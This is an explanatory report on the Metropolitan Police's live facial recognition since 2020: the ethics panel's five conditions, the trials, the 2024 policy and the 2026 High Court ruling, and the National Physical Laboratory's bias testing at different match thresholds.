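# The Metropolitan Police, the London Policing Ethics Panel's conditions and live facial recognition since 2020

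## What did the ethics panel ask for, and how did the Met answer before it began operational use?

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with a list of people the police are looking for. The Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), which polices nearly all of London, first tried it on the public in 2016 and began operational use in February 2020. In May 2019, the London Policing Ethics Panel set five conditions that it thought the Met should meet before using LFR. The panel is an independent body that advises City Hall, the Mayor of London's administration. Much of the argument about LFR in London since then has been about whether the Met satisfied those conditions.

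### How the system works

For each deployment, officers load the system with a watchlist, a set of images of people they are looking for. Most of the images come from custody photographs and police databases, though a family may supply one of a missing relative. The software converts each face on the watchlist into a template, a numerical description of its features. It does the same for every face the cameras pick up in the street, then compares each new template with those on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score reaches a preset threshold, the software produces an alert. If none does, the system deletes the passer-by's biometric data immediately, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment*.

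Someone has to choose the threshold, and a lower one flags more of the people on the list but also more people who merely look like them.

The alert shows the live image beside the watchlist image, and an officer decides whether they show the same person and whether to stop that person. In the London trials, officers usually made this decision in a control room near the cameras or in a van, but sometimes officers on the street made it using handheld devices. The police know whether the match was right only after they stop the person and check their identity.

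### Ten trials and the panel's first report

The Met ran ten trials between August 2016 and February 2019. The first two were at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and 2017, and the third was at the Remembrance Sunday ceremony in Whitehall in November 2017. In June 2018 the Met used the system at the docks in Hull to help Humberside Police, though it later referred to ten trials "across London". Two trials followed at Westfield in Stratford that summer, two in Soho in December and two in Romford in early 2019.

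The ten trials were live police operations, so the word "trial" is slightly misleading. Nearly everyone who walked past the cameras was an ordinary member of the public whom officers might stop. The Met held one trial with a watchlist of only volunteers, in April 2019, after the ten had ended. According to *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), members of the Met's evaluation team said that such an artificial setting had limited lessons for policing.

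One of the panel's early complaints was about the mixing of experiment and operation. The Mayor had set the panel up to give ethical advice on policing matters that may affect public confidence. Dr Suzanne Shale chaired it, and the other members at the time were a professor of bioethics, a professor of philosophy and law, and an executive with a background in medicine and legal services. The panel can make recommendations, but the Met does not have to follow them. *Governing Live Automated Facial Recognition Systems for Policing in England and Wales* (Duan, 2020) lists the panel among the "external advisory bodies" in the police's own governance structure. The Mayor asked the panel to look at LFR in early 2018. By then, members of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, had warned that the Met risked losing public trust if it brought in intrusive technology without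 consent (London Assembly, *Statement on facial recognition technology*).

The panel published its first report in July 2018. It found the legal basis for LFR unclear and recommended that the Met publish its view of the law before running any more trials. The Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel delivers recommendations for use of facial recognition* (2018) lists the other recommendations: the Met should explain what questions the trials were meant to answer, choose sites that would not appear to target particular communities, and tell Londoners that declining to be scanned would not be grounds for suspicion. In a passage quoted by Fussey and Murray, the panel also argued that the Met could have started with consenting people in simulated conditions if it wanted to know how well the software picks faces out of a crowd. The panel thought the Met had learned something of value, but "at the price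 of some public disquiet".

Commander Ivan Balhatchet, speaking for the Met, accepted that no specific legal framework existed. He said the Met had already acted on several of the recommendations and would finish the others by the end of the month.

The Met's statement of its legal position is dated 23 July 2018, three days after City Hall announced the panel's report and three days before the next deployment. The page footers are dated 13 July, so the Met had probably begun drafting before the panel reported. Its two police authors, Galopin and Nelson (2018), began *Live Facial Recognition, (LFR) MPS Legal Mandate* with the common law duties of the police to protect life and property, keep order, prevent offences and bring offenders to justice, then went through the statutes on human rights, data protection, surveillance cameras and freedom of information. On proportionality, they argued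 that LFR intrudes less than older ways of tracing a wanted person, such as calling on relatives and associates. That may be true for the wanted person, but it leaves out everyone else who walks past the camera. For them, Galopin and Nelson relied on two safeguards: the system discards unmatched data immediately, and a police officer takes every decision to act. They also wrote that a public consultation would follow once the ten trials had been evaluated.

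### The five conditions

The panel's final report came out on 29 May 2019. Its members did not oppose the technology. They had found "important ethical issues", but wrote that these "do not amount to reasons not to use LFR at all". The police should use it, however, only if they could meet five conditions, which the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019) gives in full. In slightly different words, they are:

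1. What LFR adds to public safety overall must outweigh any distrust that it may cause among the public.
2. There must be evidence that using the technology will not generate gender or racial bias in policing operations.
3. The police must assess and authorise every deployment, and each one must have a specific policing purpose for which it is necessary and proportionate.
4. Operators must have training in the risks of the software and understand that they are accountable.
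5. The Met and the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees the Met on the Mayor's behalf, must both develop strict guidelines that balance the benefits against the potential intrusion on the public.

A police force can go a long way towards meeting the last three conditions by writing rules, training people and keeping to the rules. Condition 2 is harder because it requires test data. Condition 1 requires a judgement about how much benefit would justify how much distrust, but its wording gives no figure and leaves open who is to judge. The panel's reasoning gives some idea of what it meant. *Facial Recognition Must Not Create Gender Or Racial Bias* (Walawalkar, 2019) quotes the panel's view that even significant and legitimate policing benefits should not come "at the expense of valued liberties". Shale herself emphasised trust between public and police, which she thought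 careless use of the software could damage.

The panel also recommended that the Met run no further trials until it had fully reviewed the results of two independent technical evaluations of the trials, which were still under way, and was confident that it could meet the conditions. The report included 14 questions for the Met to work through before it tried out any new technology.

The report drew on a survey of more than 1,000 Londoners, weighted to represent the city. Just over 57% found police use of LFR acceptable, and about 83% did when the police were looking for serious offenders. Half said it would make them feel safer, and more than a third had concerns about their privacy. The difference between the two approval figures matters for condition 1 because it suggests that public support depends heavily on who is on the watchlist, so approval of one kind of list is weak evidence of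 approval of another. The Met later cited a survey for the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, in which 82% accepted police use and 58% thought it acceptable for the police to stop them on a mistaken match.

### What the Essex researchers saw

Five weeks after the panel's report, Pete Fussey, a sociologist, and Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer, both at the University of Essex, published the fullest outside account of the trials. They had outside funding, and the Met gave them wide access. Fussey had watched the last six deployments from briefing to debriefing, and Murray led the legal analysis. The Met saw a draft and chose not to use its right of reply.

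Across the six deployments, the system produced 46 alerts, 42 of which were fit for analysis. Officers looked at the paired images and rejected 16 of the 42 as not credible. They tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases and lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people whose identity the police checked, eight were the person on the watchlist and 14 were somebody else.

Eight of the 42 alerts, or 19%, proved correct. The other 81% were not all shown to be wrong, since nobody checked the four people who disappeared or the 16 whom officers let pass. If all four of the missing had been true matches, the share would rise to 29%. I find the figure for stops more telling, because officers had already weeded out the alerts they did not believe, and still nearly two thirds of the people they checked were the wrong ones.

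The Met preferred to divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gave a far lower error rate than the Essex figure, a share of alerts. Both figures can be right, because people on the watchlist are so rare in a crowd that even a small error rate among everyone else can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose that 20,000 people who are not on the watchlist walk past, and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them, producing 20 false alerts. Five people who are on the list also walk past, and the software catches four. The error rate is then 0.1% of faces scanned, but 83% of alerts (20 out of 24). Catching all five would hardly help, since 20 of 25 alerts would still be wrong.

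A passer-by can use the rate per face to judge how likely the system is to flag them by mistake. An officer deciding how far to trust the picture on the screen needs the rate per alert, which is closer to what condition 4 is about. The campaign group Big Brother Watch also counted by alerts when it reported that 96% of matches in eight deployments between 2016 and 2018 were wrong.

Fussey and Murray also found that the trials concentrated on technical performance, and they could identify no clear research plan for measuring how useful LFR was to the police. That left little evidence of benefit to weigh under condition 1. On condition 3, they thought that the Met had not seriously considered alternatives and had no clear criteria for the watchlist, where "wanted" could mean wanted by a court or wanted for questioning. Some entries were out of date, so officers stopped people over serious offences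 that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for lesser ones.

They also described a "presumption to intervene". At the second Romford deployment, street officers with handheld devices often overruled the control room's decisions not to stop someone, but never its decisions to make a stop. Officers also treated avoiding the cameras as suspicious, although the panel had asked the Met to tell Londoners that it would not be seen that way. Five of the six observed deployments came after that advice, and City Hall said in May 2019 that the Met had already incorporated the panel's 2018 recommendations.

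Fussey and Murray concluded that LFR had no explicit legal basis. Of the sources in the Met's mandate, they thought only the common law and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 could supply even an implicit one, and they doubted that either was clear enough for people to foresee how the police would use LFR. They thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful, but no court ever ruled on them. In September 2019 the High Court found for South Wales Police in a similar case brought by the campaigner Ed Bridges, and the Met relied on that judgment when it went ahead. In August 2020, after the Met had begun operational use, the Court of Appeal held that the Welsh force's legal framework was inadequate.

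### From the report to Stratford

The Met and City Hall both responded on the day the panel reported, but City Hall went further. In a statement reprinted in Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019), the Met welcomed the report, announced that the trials were over and said that the findings would inform a decision on whether to adopt LFR. Balhatchet spoke of additional conditions that the Met "may wish to adopt". He also said that more than half of respondents found LFR acceptable and would feel safer with it, though the share who would feel safer was only half. Sophie Linden, the Deputy Mayor for Policing and Crime, said City Hall would work with the Met to "ensure the panel's recommendations are addressed before further deployment".

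The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, repeated that promise in August to Siân Berry, a Green member of the London Assembly. By November the Met Commissioner, Cressida Dick, sounded impatient. *Police told to 'take a breath' over facial recognition technology* (Osley, 2019) reported that she told the Assembly it would be "a disgrace" if people were still talking in 2025 without a decision. She also said that she was free to choose tactics and technologies, though she wanted public support. At the same session, Khan complained that the government and Parliament had been slow to legislate.

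The Met replied to the panel in writing. In its data protection assessment, whose consultation log runs to January 2020, the Met states that it "has responded" to the report and the five conditions, and links to the response on City Hall's website. The response is probably Assistant Commissioner Nick Ephgrave's letter to the Mayor about LFR, which City Hall lists among its publications without a date.

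Elsewhere the Met says very little about what it did in response to the conditions. The assessment's table of consultation results lists the outcome for the panel as "Incorporated into governance documents" and the outcome for MOPAC as continuing engagement and consultation. The MOPAC entry does not seem to amount to the strict guidelines that condition 5 required from both MOPAC and the Met. For the public consultation that Galopin and Nelson had promised, the log has two entries, one for briefings for the Met's own staff and one for leaflets and signs for the public at each deployment. The Met also invited Liberty and Big Brother Watch, two groups opposed to LFR, to watch the trials, and discussed their concerns with them.

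The assessment addresses conditions 3 and 4 more fully. Every deployment needs authorisation, trained staff review every alert, and an officer must be satisfied that there is a lawful, necessary and proportionate reason before approaching anyone. The Met also quoted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's finding that the software's algorithm was "on many measures, the most accurate we have evaluated". Overall accuracy does not settle condition 2, though, because software can do well on average and still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the Met's system for such differences came out only in 2023.

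On 16 January 2020 Dick met Khan, with Linden and senior officials present. The Mayor of London (2020) published a note of the meeting. Its only sentence on LFR records that the Commissioner briefed the Mayor on the Met's intention to use the technology and on "the work it had undertaken to implement the conditions". The note doesn't describe that work, or record whether Khan was satisfied with it or whether anyone had asked the panel.

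Eight days later, on 24 January, the Met announced that operational use would start within four weeks. According to Thompson (2020), in *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition*, officers would put the cameras where they thought serious offenders were most likely to be and use watchlists of up to 2,500 people, most of them suspected of serious violence, gun and knife crime or child sexual exploitation. The Met's guidance document for operational use is dated the same day.

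The Met first used live facial recognition operationally on 11 February in Stratford, where it had held two of its trials. In the London Assembly's *Met facial going live today 'yet another infringement of basic rights'* (2020), published the same day, Berry objected that the Met was going ahead "without satisfying the conditions" the panel had set.

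## What rules has the Met published for who is sought, where and on whose authority?

The Met's rules for using live facial recognition were less than a month old when it put up cameras in Stratford in February 2020. It replaced the rules in September 2024, less than four months after a man whom its system had wrongly identified took the force to court. The rules are the Met's main response to the panel's conditions 3 (necessity and proportionality) and 4 (training and accountability), and to the Met's half of condition 5 (strict guidelines).

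### The documents since 2020

The Met published several documents around the time of the launch:

- The guidance document set out the objectives of LFR and told officers how to use it.
- The legal mandate, first written in 2018, gave the Met's view of its powers.
- The data protection impact assessment dealt with risks to personal data. The Metropolitan Police treated it as a template, which staff had to review before each deployment, adapt where necessary and send to the data protection officer for approval.
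- In the Metropolitan Police's *Equality Impact Assessment*, the Met described LFR as one more operational tool, alongside number plate recognition, knife arches and body-worn video.
- In the Metropolitan Police's *Self Assessment Tool*, the Met checked its plans against the national code of practice for surveillance cameras. For the problem that LFR was supposed to solve, it referred readers to two of the other documents.

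A later, undated Metropolitan Police web page referred readers to "Standard Operating Procedures" for the rules on watchlists and locations. The College of Policing's national guidance for forces, *Live facial recognition*, takes account of court judgments and, like the Met's rules, covers only overt use.

In September 2024 the Met withdrew its earlier policy documents and published the "MPS Overt LFR Policy Document" (the 2024 policy). It is accompanied by a new data protection assessment, an equality assessment, a legal mandate and a document on handling sensitive data. Officers apply for each deployment on LFR Form 1.

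### What the Court of Appeal found wrong in South Wales

The London Assembly member Zoë Garbett (2026) complained in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that no Act of Parliament specifically allows the police to use LFR. They rely on general powers instead. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows them to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which means that people must be able to find the rules and roughly foresee how the police will apply them. A force's published policy can meet much of that requirement, so the wording of the Met's policy matters more than that of an ordinary staff manual.

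The Court of Appeal applied this test to South Wales Police in August 2020, in the case brought by Ed Bridges. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment on the Met's 2024 policy, summarises the ruling. The Court of Appeal did not object to the Welsh force putting suspects, people wanted on warrants and vulnerable people on its watchlist. But the force could also add "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone, and it had no criteria for where the cameras could go. The Court of Appeal concluded that individual officers had too much discretion over who could be put on the watchlist and where the cameras could be used.

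The Court of Appeal ruled against Bridges on another point, holding that LFR had a negligible effect on someone who walked past the cameras, was not on the list and was not stopped, and that this effect did not carry more weight when thousands of other people experienced it too. The court also called the automatic deletion of unmatched data "crucial" and said policies should require it.

### The three permitted uses

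The 2024 policy allows LFR only for hotspots, protective security operations and deployments based on specific intelligence. Each has its own rules on places and people.

| Permitted use | Where cameras may go | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Crime hotspot | In the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres | Suspects whom the local police command seeks for offence types authorised for that hotspot; suspects in serious crime; people wanted by the courts; people under certain court orders; offenders under public protection supervision |
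| Missing person hotspot | The same | All missing people the Met is looking for |
| Protective security operation | Within about 300 metres of the site or event, or near its closest transport access points | People with terrorism, explosives or national security convictions or cautions; suspects in serious crime or crime that threatens public safety; people wanted by the courts; people under certain court or travel bans; offenders under public protection supervision; people sought for counter-terrorism examination |
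| Specific intelligence | Where intelligence suggests that the person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crime; people wanted by the courts; offenders under public protection supervision; missing or vulnerable people; victims of serious crime |

Protective security operations cover critical national infrastructure, and public events where intelligence points to a likely threat to public safety. The Met used LFR at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and at Heathrow Airport that November.

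Most of the legal argument has been about crime hotspots. A hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Officers can judge this from crime data, intelligence or "operational experience as to future criminality". Each area is compared only with others in the same command, so even the safest parts of London have crime hotspots. Because a place can qualify on either measure, the definition could cover between a quarter and half of each command's territory.

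The Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director responsible for LFR, told the High Court that analysts score each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes did and the number of days on which they happened. They also adjust each score to account for the surrounding hexagons, so a cluster of robberies just over a boundary still counts.

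### One deployment, from application to alert

On 6 January 2026 the Met ran LFR for six hours on the High Street in Ilford, east London, as a crime hotspot deployment. Under the policy, an officer first had to apply on LFR Form 1. The application had to name the main types of offence in the hotspot and include assessments of the effects on the community, equality and data protection. The permitted offence types range from theft and drugs to terrorism and immigration offences. A group chaired by a Deputy Assistant Commissioner decides which hotspots get the equipment.

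The authorising officer then had to approve the offence types and decide whether the deployment was proportionate, in three stages:

1. Is it likely to achieve its policing objective, judging by crime data, intelligence or operational experience?
2. Could the police achieve the objective by a less intrusive method? If so, the officer should refuse.
3. Does it strike a fair balance between the policing benefit and the interference with people's rights?

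At the third stage, a deployment should be harder to justify the more people it affects and the more serious the interference. Under the policy, officers should take particular care near sites such as clinics, schools, places of worship and polling stations, and consider whether cameras might discourage people from joining a protest.

The second stage addresses Fussey and Murray's criticism that the Met had not seriously considered alternatives during the trials. It is harder to tell how thoroughly officers answer the question, because the High Court saw only a blank copy of the form. Completed forms would be better evidence on condition 3.

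The Ilford watchlist had 16,843 entries, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). On the same day the Met used a list of 16,834 in Harrow, on the other side of London, and two days later it used lists of 16,846 in Harlesden and 16,844 in Hammersmith. The Met was probably using much the same list everywhere, since it would be odd for lists drawn up for four different places to differ by at most 12 entries, though similar sizes do not prove that the names were the same. In January 2020, Tony Thompson reported that each deployment would have a "bespoke" list of no more than 2,500 people.

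The policy allows the watchlist for any crime hotspot to include people suspected of serious crime, people wanted by the courts and offenders under public protection supervision, whether or not they have any connection with the area.

The Met normally has to announce deployments in advance on its website and through other channels such as social media, but it can skip this in urgent cases or where notice would compromise an intelligence operation. On the day, it must put up signs outside the area the cameras scan, use marked police vehicles or hoardings, and have officers there who can answer questions.

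A "Gold" commander has overall responsibility for the deployment, and a "Silver" commander runs it on the ground and can stop it at any time. Officers must log the planning and the operation. The policy also sets training requirements for the people who operate the system, maintain it and respond to alerts. This addresses condition 4 more fully than a general promise of human review would, because it assigns specific responsibilities. But no step in the procedure that Holgate and Farbey describe requires approval from anyone outside the Met.

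When the system produces an alert, trained officers must consider whether something about the person, the software or the surroundings might have caused it. Under the policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop and is not enough by itself to justify an arrest, search or detention, but officers will generally be expected to approach the person. This expectation is close to the "presumption to intervene" that Fussey and Murray criticised, although officers now have written limits on what they may do next.

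In Ilford the cameras picked up about 18,285 faces and the system produced 12 alerts, all of which the Met recorded as correct. Officers made seven arrests, recorded another outcome in two cases and took no action in three. A correct alert does not always give officers a reason to act, since the list may include people who are complying with court orders.

On the operator's screen, the system blurs the faces of everyone who does not trigger an alert, and it still deletes their biometric data immediately. The Met must delete the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the video within 31 days.

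### Shaun Thompson's stop and the court case

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to protect young people from violence, walked past LFR cameras near London Bridge. The system matched him with his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breaching bail, after he was accused of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

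The officers' response is more troubling for condition 4 than the software's confusion of two brothers, which is understandable. Although they doubted that Thompson was the man on the list, they questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. They ended the stop after checking police records on his brother. Thompson also showed them a picture of his passport on his phone.

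Three weeks later, the Met decided to review its LFR policy. In May, Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who had seen the stop, took the Met to court. In June, the Met accepted that parts of its policy were unclear and could make the policy look more permissive than intended. After the new policy came out, the claimants challenged it instead and dropped their challenge to the old rules under a settlement that included a payment to Thompson. So no court has judged the rules the Met used for its first four and a half years of operational LFR.

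In the claim that reached the High Court in January 2026, Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy did almost nothing to limit where the Met could put LFR cameras, according to Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police needs effective constraints on live facial recognition use, court hears*. If so, the interference with privacy, free expression and assembly would not be in accordance with the law. They accepted that the police have the power to use LFR and did not argue that its use was disproportionate.

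#### How much of London?

Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated for the claimants that crime hotspots could cover 47% of the Met's area and access routes another 38%, or 85% in total. Chiswick replied that Utley had included the Thames, private houses and back gardens, and had counted everything within 300 metres of a hotspot, although the policy allows only access routes. In the Met's own model, 25% of London was in crime hotspots, but only 7.6% was in parts of hotspots where officers could set up cameras. Utley then recalculated using only roads, paths and similar land, and got 52% in hotspots and 10% on access routes, or 62% in total.

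Utley's 62% and the Met's 7.6% probably measure different things. Utley's figure seems to be a share of London's roads and paths, while the Met's seems to be a share of all the land and water in London and does not appear to include access routes. It is fairer to compare the Met's 25% with Utley's original 47%, because both describe hotspots before removing the places where cameras cannot go. The definition of a hotspot may explain some of that gap. Chiswick's account of the scoring does not mention whether crime is rising, and a single top quarter would give about 25%. Also counting the places where crime is rising fastest could bring the total close to Utley's figure.

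Holgate and Farbey did not choose between the estimates. They refused to admit Utley's reports, reasoning that the share of a city a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful. They also rejected the claim that the Met could choose almost any crowded place. Utley had not studied how busy the hotspots were, and Chiswick listed busy places that did not qualify, including Tower Bridge and Tate Modern. One hotspot deployment, at Westfield in Shepherd's Bush, had recorded about 97 faces a minute, while another, in Thornton Heath, had recorded about nine.

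#### Watchlists used more than once

The claimants also pointed out that some watchlists from 2023 and 2024 were exactly the same size, which suggested that the Met had used one list in different places and hoped that somebody on it would walk past. The judges agreed that coincidence did not easily explain why lists of 10,000 to 17,000 names would match in size. But they drew no legal conclusion, because the claimants had not made reuse part of their formal case and because the judges thought it concerned how the Met applied its policy rather than whether the policy was clear enough.

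They also said that adding people with no local connection to a list makes no difference to the rights of innocent passers-by, provided that the list can locate somebody. That is doubtful, because a longer list gives the software more people to confuse a passer-by with. Test figures quoted earlier in the same judgment show a false match rate roughly ten times as high with a watchlist of 10,000 as with one of 1,000.

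#### The equality commission

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that promotes and enforces equality law, intervened in the case. Local Government Lawyer reported that the commission's chief executive, John Kirkpatrick, accepted that LFR could help fight serious crime but said the Met's policy "falls short" of the clear rules required. According to Computer Weekly, the commission considered the Met's approach incompatible with the Convention rights to privacy, free expression and assembly.

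In court, the commission argued that LFR had become a form of mass surveillance and that the judges should treat it as more intrusive than the Court of Appeal had in 2020. Its statistician calculated that in 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025 the Met had scanned the faces of about 1.7 million people, using watchlists that averaged 15,537 names. Each deployment led to an average of about nine positive identifications, or 0.06% of the watchlist. The commission also wanted a higher standard of justification for using LFR at protests. The judges found no evidence that the technology had changed significantly since Bridges, and said that the concern about protests might be important but was not the question before them.

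#### Why the claim failed

Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The legal test was whether the rules prevented officers from acting on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection", and the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) noted that the breadth of a power does not decide that question. The judges thought that the policy's limits on purpose, people and places worked together, with the proportionality test further checking all of them. They read "operational experience" as the Met's organisational knowledge, applied to a specific question about crime rates, and not as one officer's hunch. South Wales Police, by contrast, had had no criteria for locations. The claimants had not identified any particular safeguard missing from the Met's policy.

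The ruling is good evidence that the Met's guidelines are now clear enough to count as law, and so that it has largely met its half of condition 5. It is much weaker evidence on condition 3, because nobody asked the judges to decide whether the policy or any deployment under it was proportionate. The claimants also did not argue that the Met had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. The judges said that the risk of racial discrimination had been "no more than faintly asserted". They also stressed that it was not for the court to decide whether LFR is a good idea.

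They also declined to consider evidence about how officers behave in practice. Carlo had described poor signage at deployments and an officer near London Bridge in February 2024 who called covering one's face "suspicious activity". If her account is right, some officers were still treating people who avoided the cameras as suspects more than five years after the panel had asked the Met to tell Londoners that this would not happen.

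It is unclear whether Thompson and Carlo have tried to appeal. No appeal seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

### A late revision and a promised law

The 2024 policy has apparently not changed since the Met published it. The Met said on its website that it was reviewing its LFR documents and expected to publish new versions by March 2026, and that the existing ones would stay in force in the meantime. The notice was still there in mid-November. The Met has not waited for the new version before expanding its use of LFR. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported in June that the force was about to introduce LFR in the West End and Soho, and that critics accused the police of "rushing ahead" without regulation.

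The government has promised legislation. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee police use of this and future technologies. Until new legislation takes effect, most of the detailed limits on LFR in London are rules that the Met wrote for itself and can change, provided that they stay clear enough to satisfy the courts.

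## What did the National Physical Laboratory test, and does it show an absence of bias?

In condition 2, the panel asked for evidence that LFR would not generate gender or racial bias in policing operations. The Met's main evidence is a test by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. The results came out in April 2023, more than three years after operational use began.

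### The evidence in 2020

The Met had already evaluated its trials with the NPL, and Mansfield (2023) later summarised the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. On average across four deployments, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images, the software recognised about 72% of the watchlisted people who walked past and wrongly flagged about one in 1,000 other passers-by.

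Those are averages for the whole crowd and do not show whether results differed between groups. According to Police Professional's *MPS commissioner calls for legal framework on police use of AI*, Cressida Dick said in a speech on 24 February 2020, less than two weeks after the first operational deployment, that some cheap algorithms had an ethnic bias but the Met's did not. The only bias, she said, was that it was "slightly harder to identify a wanted woman than a wanted man". That suggests that the Met had compared results by sex, probably in the trials. The same day, Walawalkar (2020) reported in *Cressida Dick’s Facial Recognition Remarks ‘Misleading And Dangerous’* that critics had called her remarks about the technology misleading and dangerous.

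The Metropolitan Police was more cautious about age in its equality assessment. It warned staff that LFR might have performance problems if they used it to look for a child under 13, and told them to ask the LFR team for advice.

ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments* cites a 2022 University of Cambridge audit that found no published evaluation of racial or gender bias in the technology. According to the audit, the Met had carried out an internal evaluation but had not disclosed the results.

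The software, made by the Japanese company NEC, also changed. The American test results that the Metropolitan Police cited in early 2020 were for an algorithm labelled NEC-3. The NPL later tested a version called NeoFace V4, and Mansfield attributed the trial figures to earlier versions. The NPL's results are therefore poor evidence about how the trials treated different groups.

### How the NPL tested the system

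In August 2021 the Met won Home Office funding for a fuller test. South Wales Police, which used the same software, also took part. The NPL collected its data in July and August 2022 at five live deployments, three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. The report is dated March 2023, and the police published it on 5 April.

Mansfield's team recruited 405 participants aged 12 to 76, most through agencies that supply film and television extras. The under-18s were police cadets. Of the 405, 170 described themselves as White, 111 as Black and 98 as Asian. The ethnicity comparison left out people of mixed and other backgrounds so that the three main groups could be larger.

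The participants walked past the cameras repeatedly among the ordinary crowd, and staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge after every pass. None of them was on the police's watchlist that day, so they did not trigger real stops. The NPL later replayed the camera footage through the software against two lists of its own. One held custody-style photographs of the participants, and the other held about 178,000 real custody images from the Met's files, with equal numbers of men and women from each of the three ethnic groups.

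This gave the NPL two rates, each from about 4,000 walks:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the software correctly matches when they pass the camera.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom it wrongly matches with somebody who is.

The barcodes allowed the NPL to measure the second rate. If the software matched a participant with one of the 178,000 custody images, the NPL knew that the match was wrong. It had to ignore matches between those images and other passers-by because nobody knew who those people were.

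The NPL used a very large list because false matches are rare, and a list of ordinary size might have produced none to study. It then scaled the results down, assuming that the false positive rate rises in proportion to the length of the list. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023), the NPL treated the software as a black box, measuring its outputs without examining how the algorithm worked.

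The test conditions were mostly realistic. However, participants were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Their watchlist photographs were also new and of high quality, which may have made the participants easier to recognise than someone whose custody photograph is several years old.

### The results at different thresholds

The NPL based its main findings on a threshold of 0.6, the software's default. At that setting the software correctly matched 89% of the participants' walks. The false positive rate was about 0.017%, or one person in 6,000, with a watchlist of 10,000 images, and about 0.002% with a watchlist of 1,000.

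Changing the threshold changed both rates. The last column below shows how many participants the software wrongly matched at least once against the full list of 178,000.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate, list of 10,000 | People wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | under 0.004% | None |
| 0.62 | 82% | under 0.004% | 1 Black |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 2 Asian, 4 Black |
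| 0.60, with looser face detection | 89% | 0.017% | 4 Asian, 3 Black |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 4 Asian, 11 Black |
| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 8 Asian, 22 Black, 3 White |

At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly matched about one in five Black participants and fewer than one in 50 White participants. Mansfield found that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, and recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where operationally possible.

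The Met ran its ten trials at a face-match threshold of 0.55, according to *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), by Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. That is lower than any threshold the NPL tested. The centre inferred that the technology would have worked less well for Black people than for White people in those trials. The inference is reasonable, though the trials used older software than the NPL tested.

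In operational use the Met kept the threshold at 0.6 until June 2024, raised it to 0.62 that July and has used 0.64 since. The higher threshold reduces the risk of false alerts, but it also means the familiar 89% identification rate no longer applies. The NPL's figure for 0.64 is 79%, so the software would miss about one in five people on the watchlist who pass the cameras. Looser face detection might recover some of them.

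The Met chose these settings itself. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reported in July 2024 that no law or formal policy required a particular threshold. Lindsey Chiswick suggested that the police might lower it in an emergency such as an ongoing terrorist attack. If they lowered it far enough, it could return to the range in which the NPL found a racial difference.

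### Why were there so few false alerts?

The equality commission's figures for September 2024 to May 2025 make it possible to compare the test with what happened in the street. Neither the NPL nor the commission published the following calculation, which applies the NPL's rate at 0.6 to the commission's exact count of faces and average watchlist size:

1,707,194 faces × 0.017% × (15,537 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 450 false alerts

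The Met recorded at most 12. It reported 10 for the year to September 2025, and the Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, gave a figure of 12 for 2025 in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

Most of the gap probably comes from the threshold. The calculation uses the rate at 0.6, whereas the Met was using 0.64, at which the NPL saw no false matches. When none occur in 4,000 walks, a common statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at about three in 4,000, which scales to roughly 110 false alerts for the commission's count of faces. The test is therefore consistent with 10 or 12 false alerts, but also with many more. The real uncertainty is wider still because each participant walked past about ten times.

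The make-up of the watchlist also matters. The NPL's had equal numbers of men and women, and of people from each ethnic group, while the Met's reflects who the police are looking for. The count of faces may also include some people more than once, which would inflate the prediction.

The Met's records could also be incomplete. Big Brother Watch said its observers had seen people trigger an alert and walk on without being stopped, and that the Met had sometimes recorded such matches as correct without further checks. This would make the recorded number too low, but it would have to happen very often to explain a gap of more than 400.

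The system has almost certainly become more accurate. False alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to deployment records reported by South West Londoner.

### From "not significant" to "no bias"

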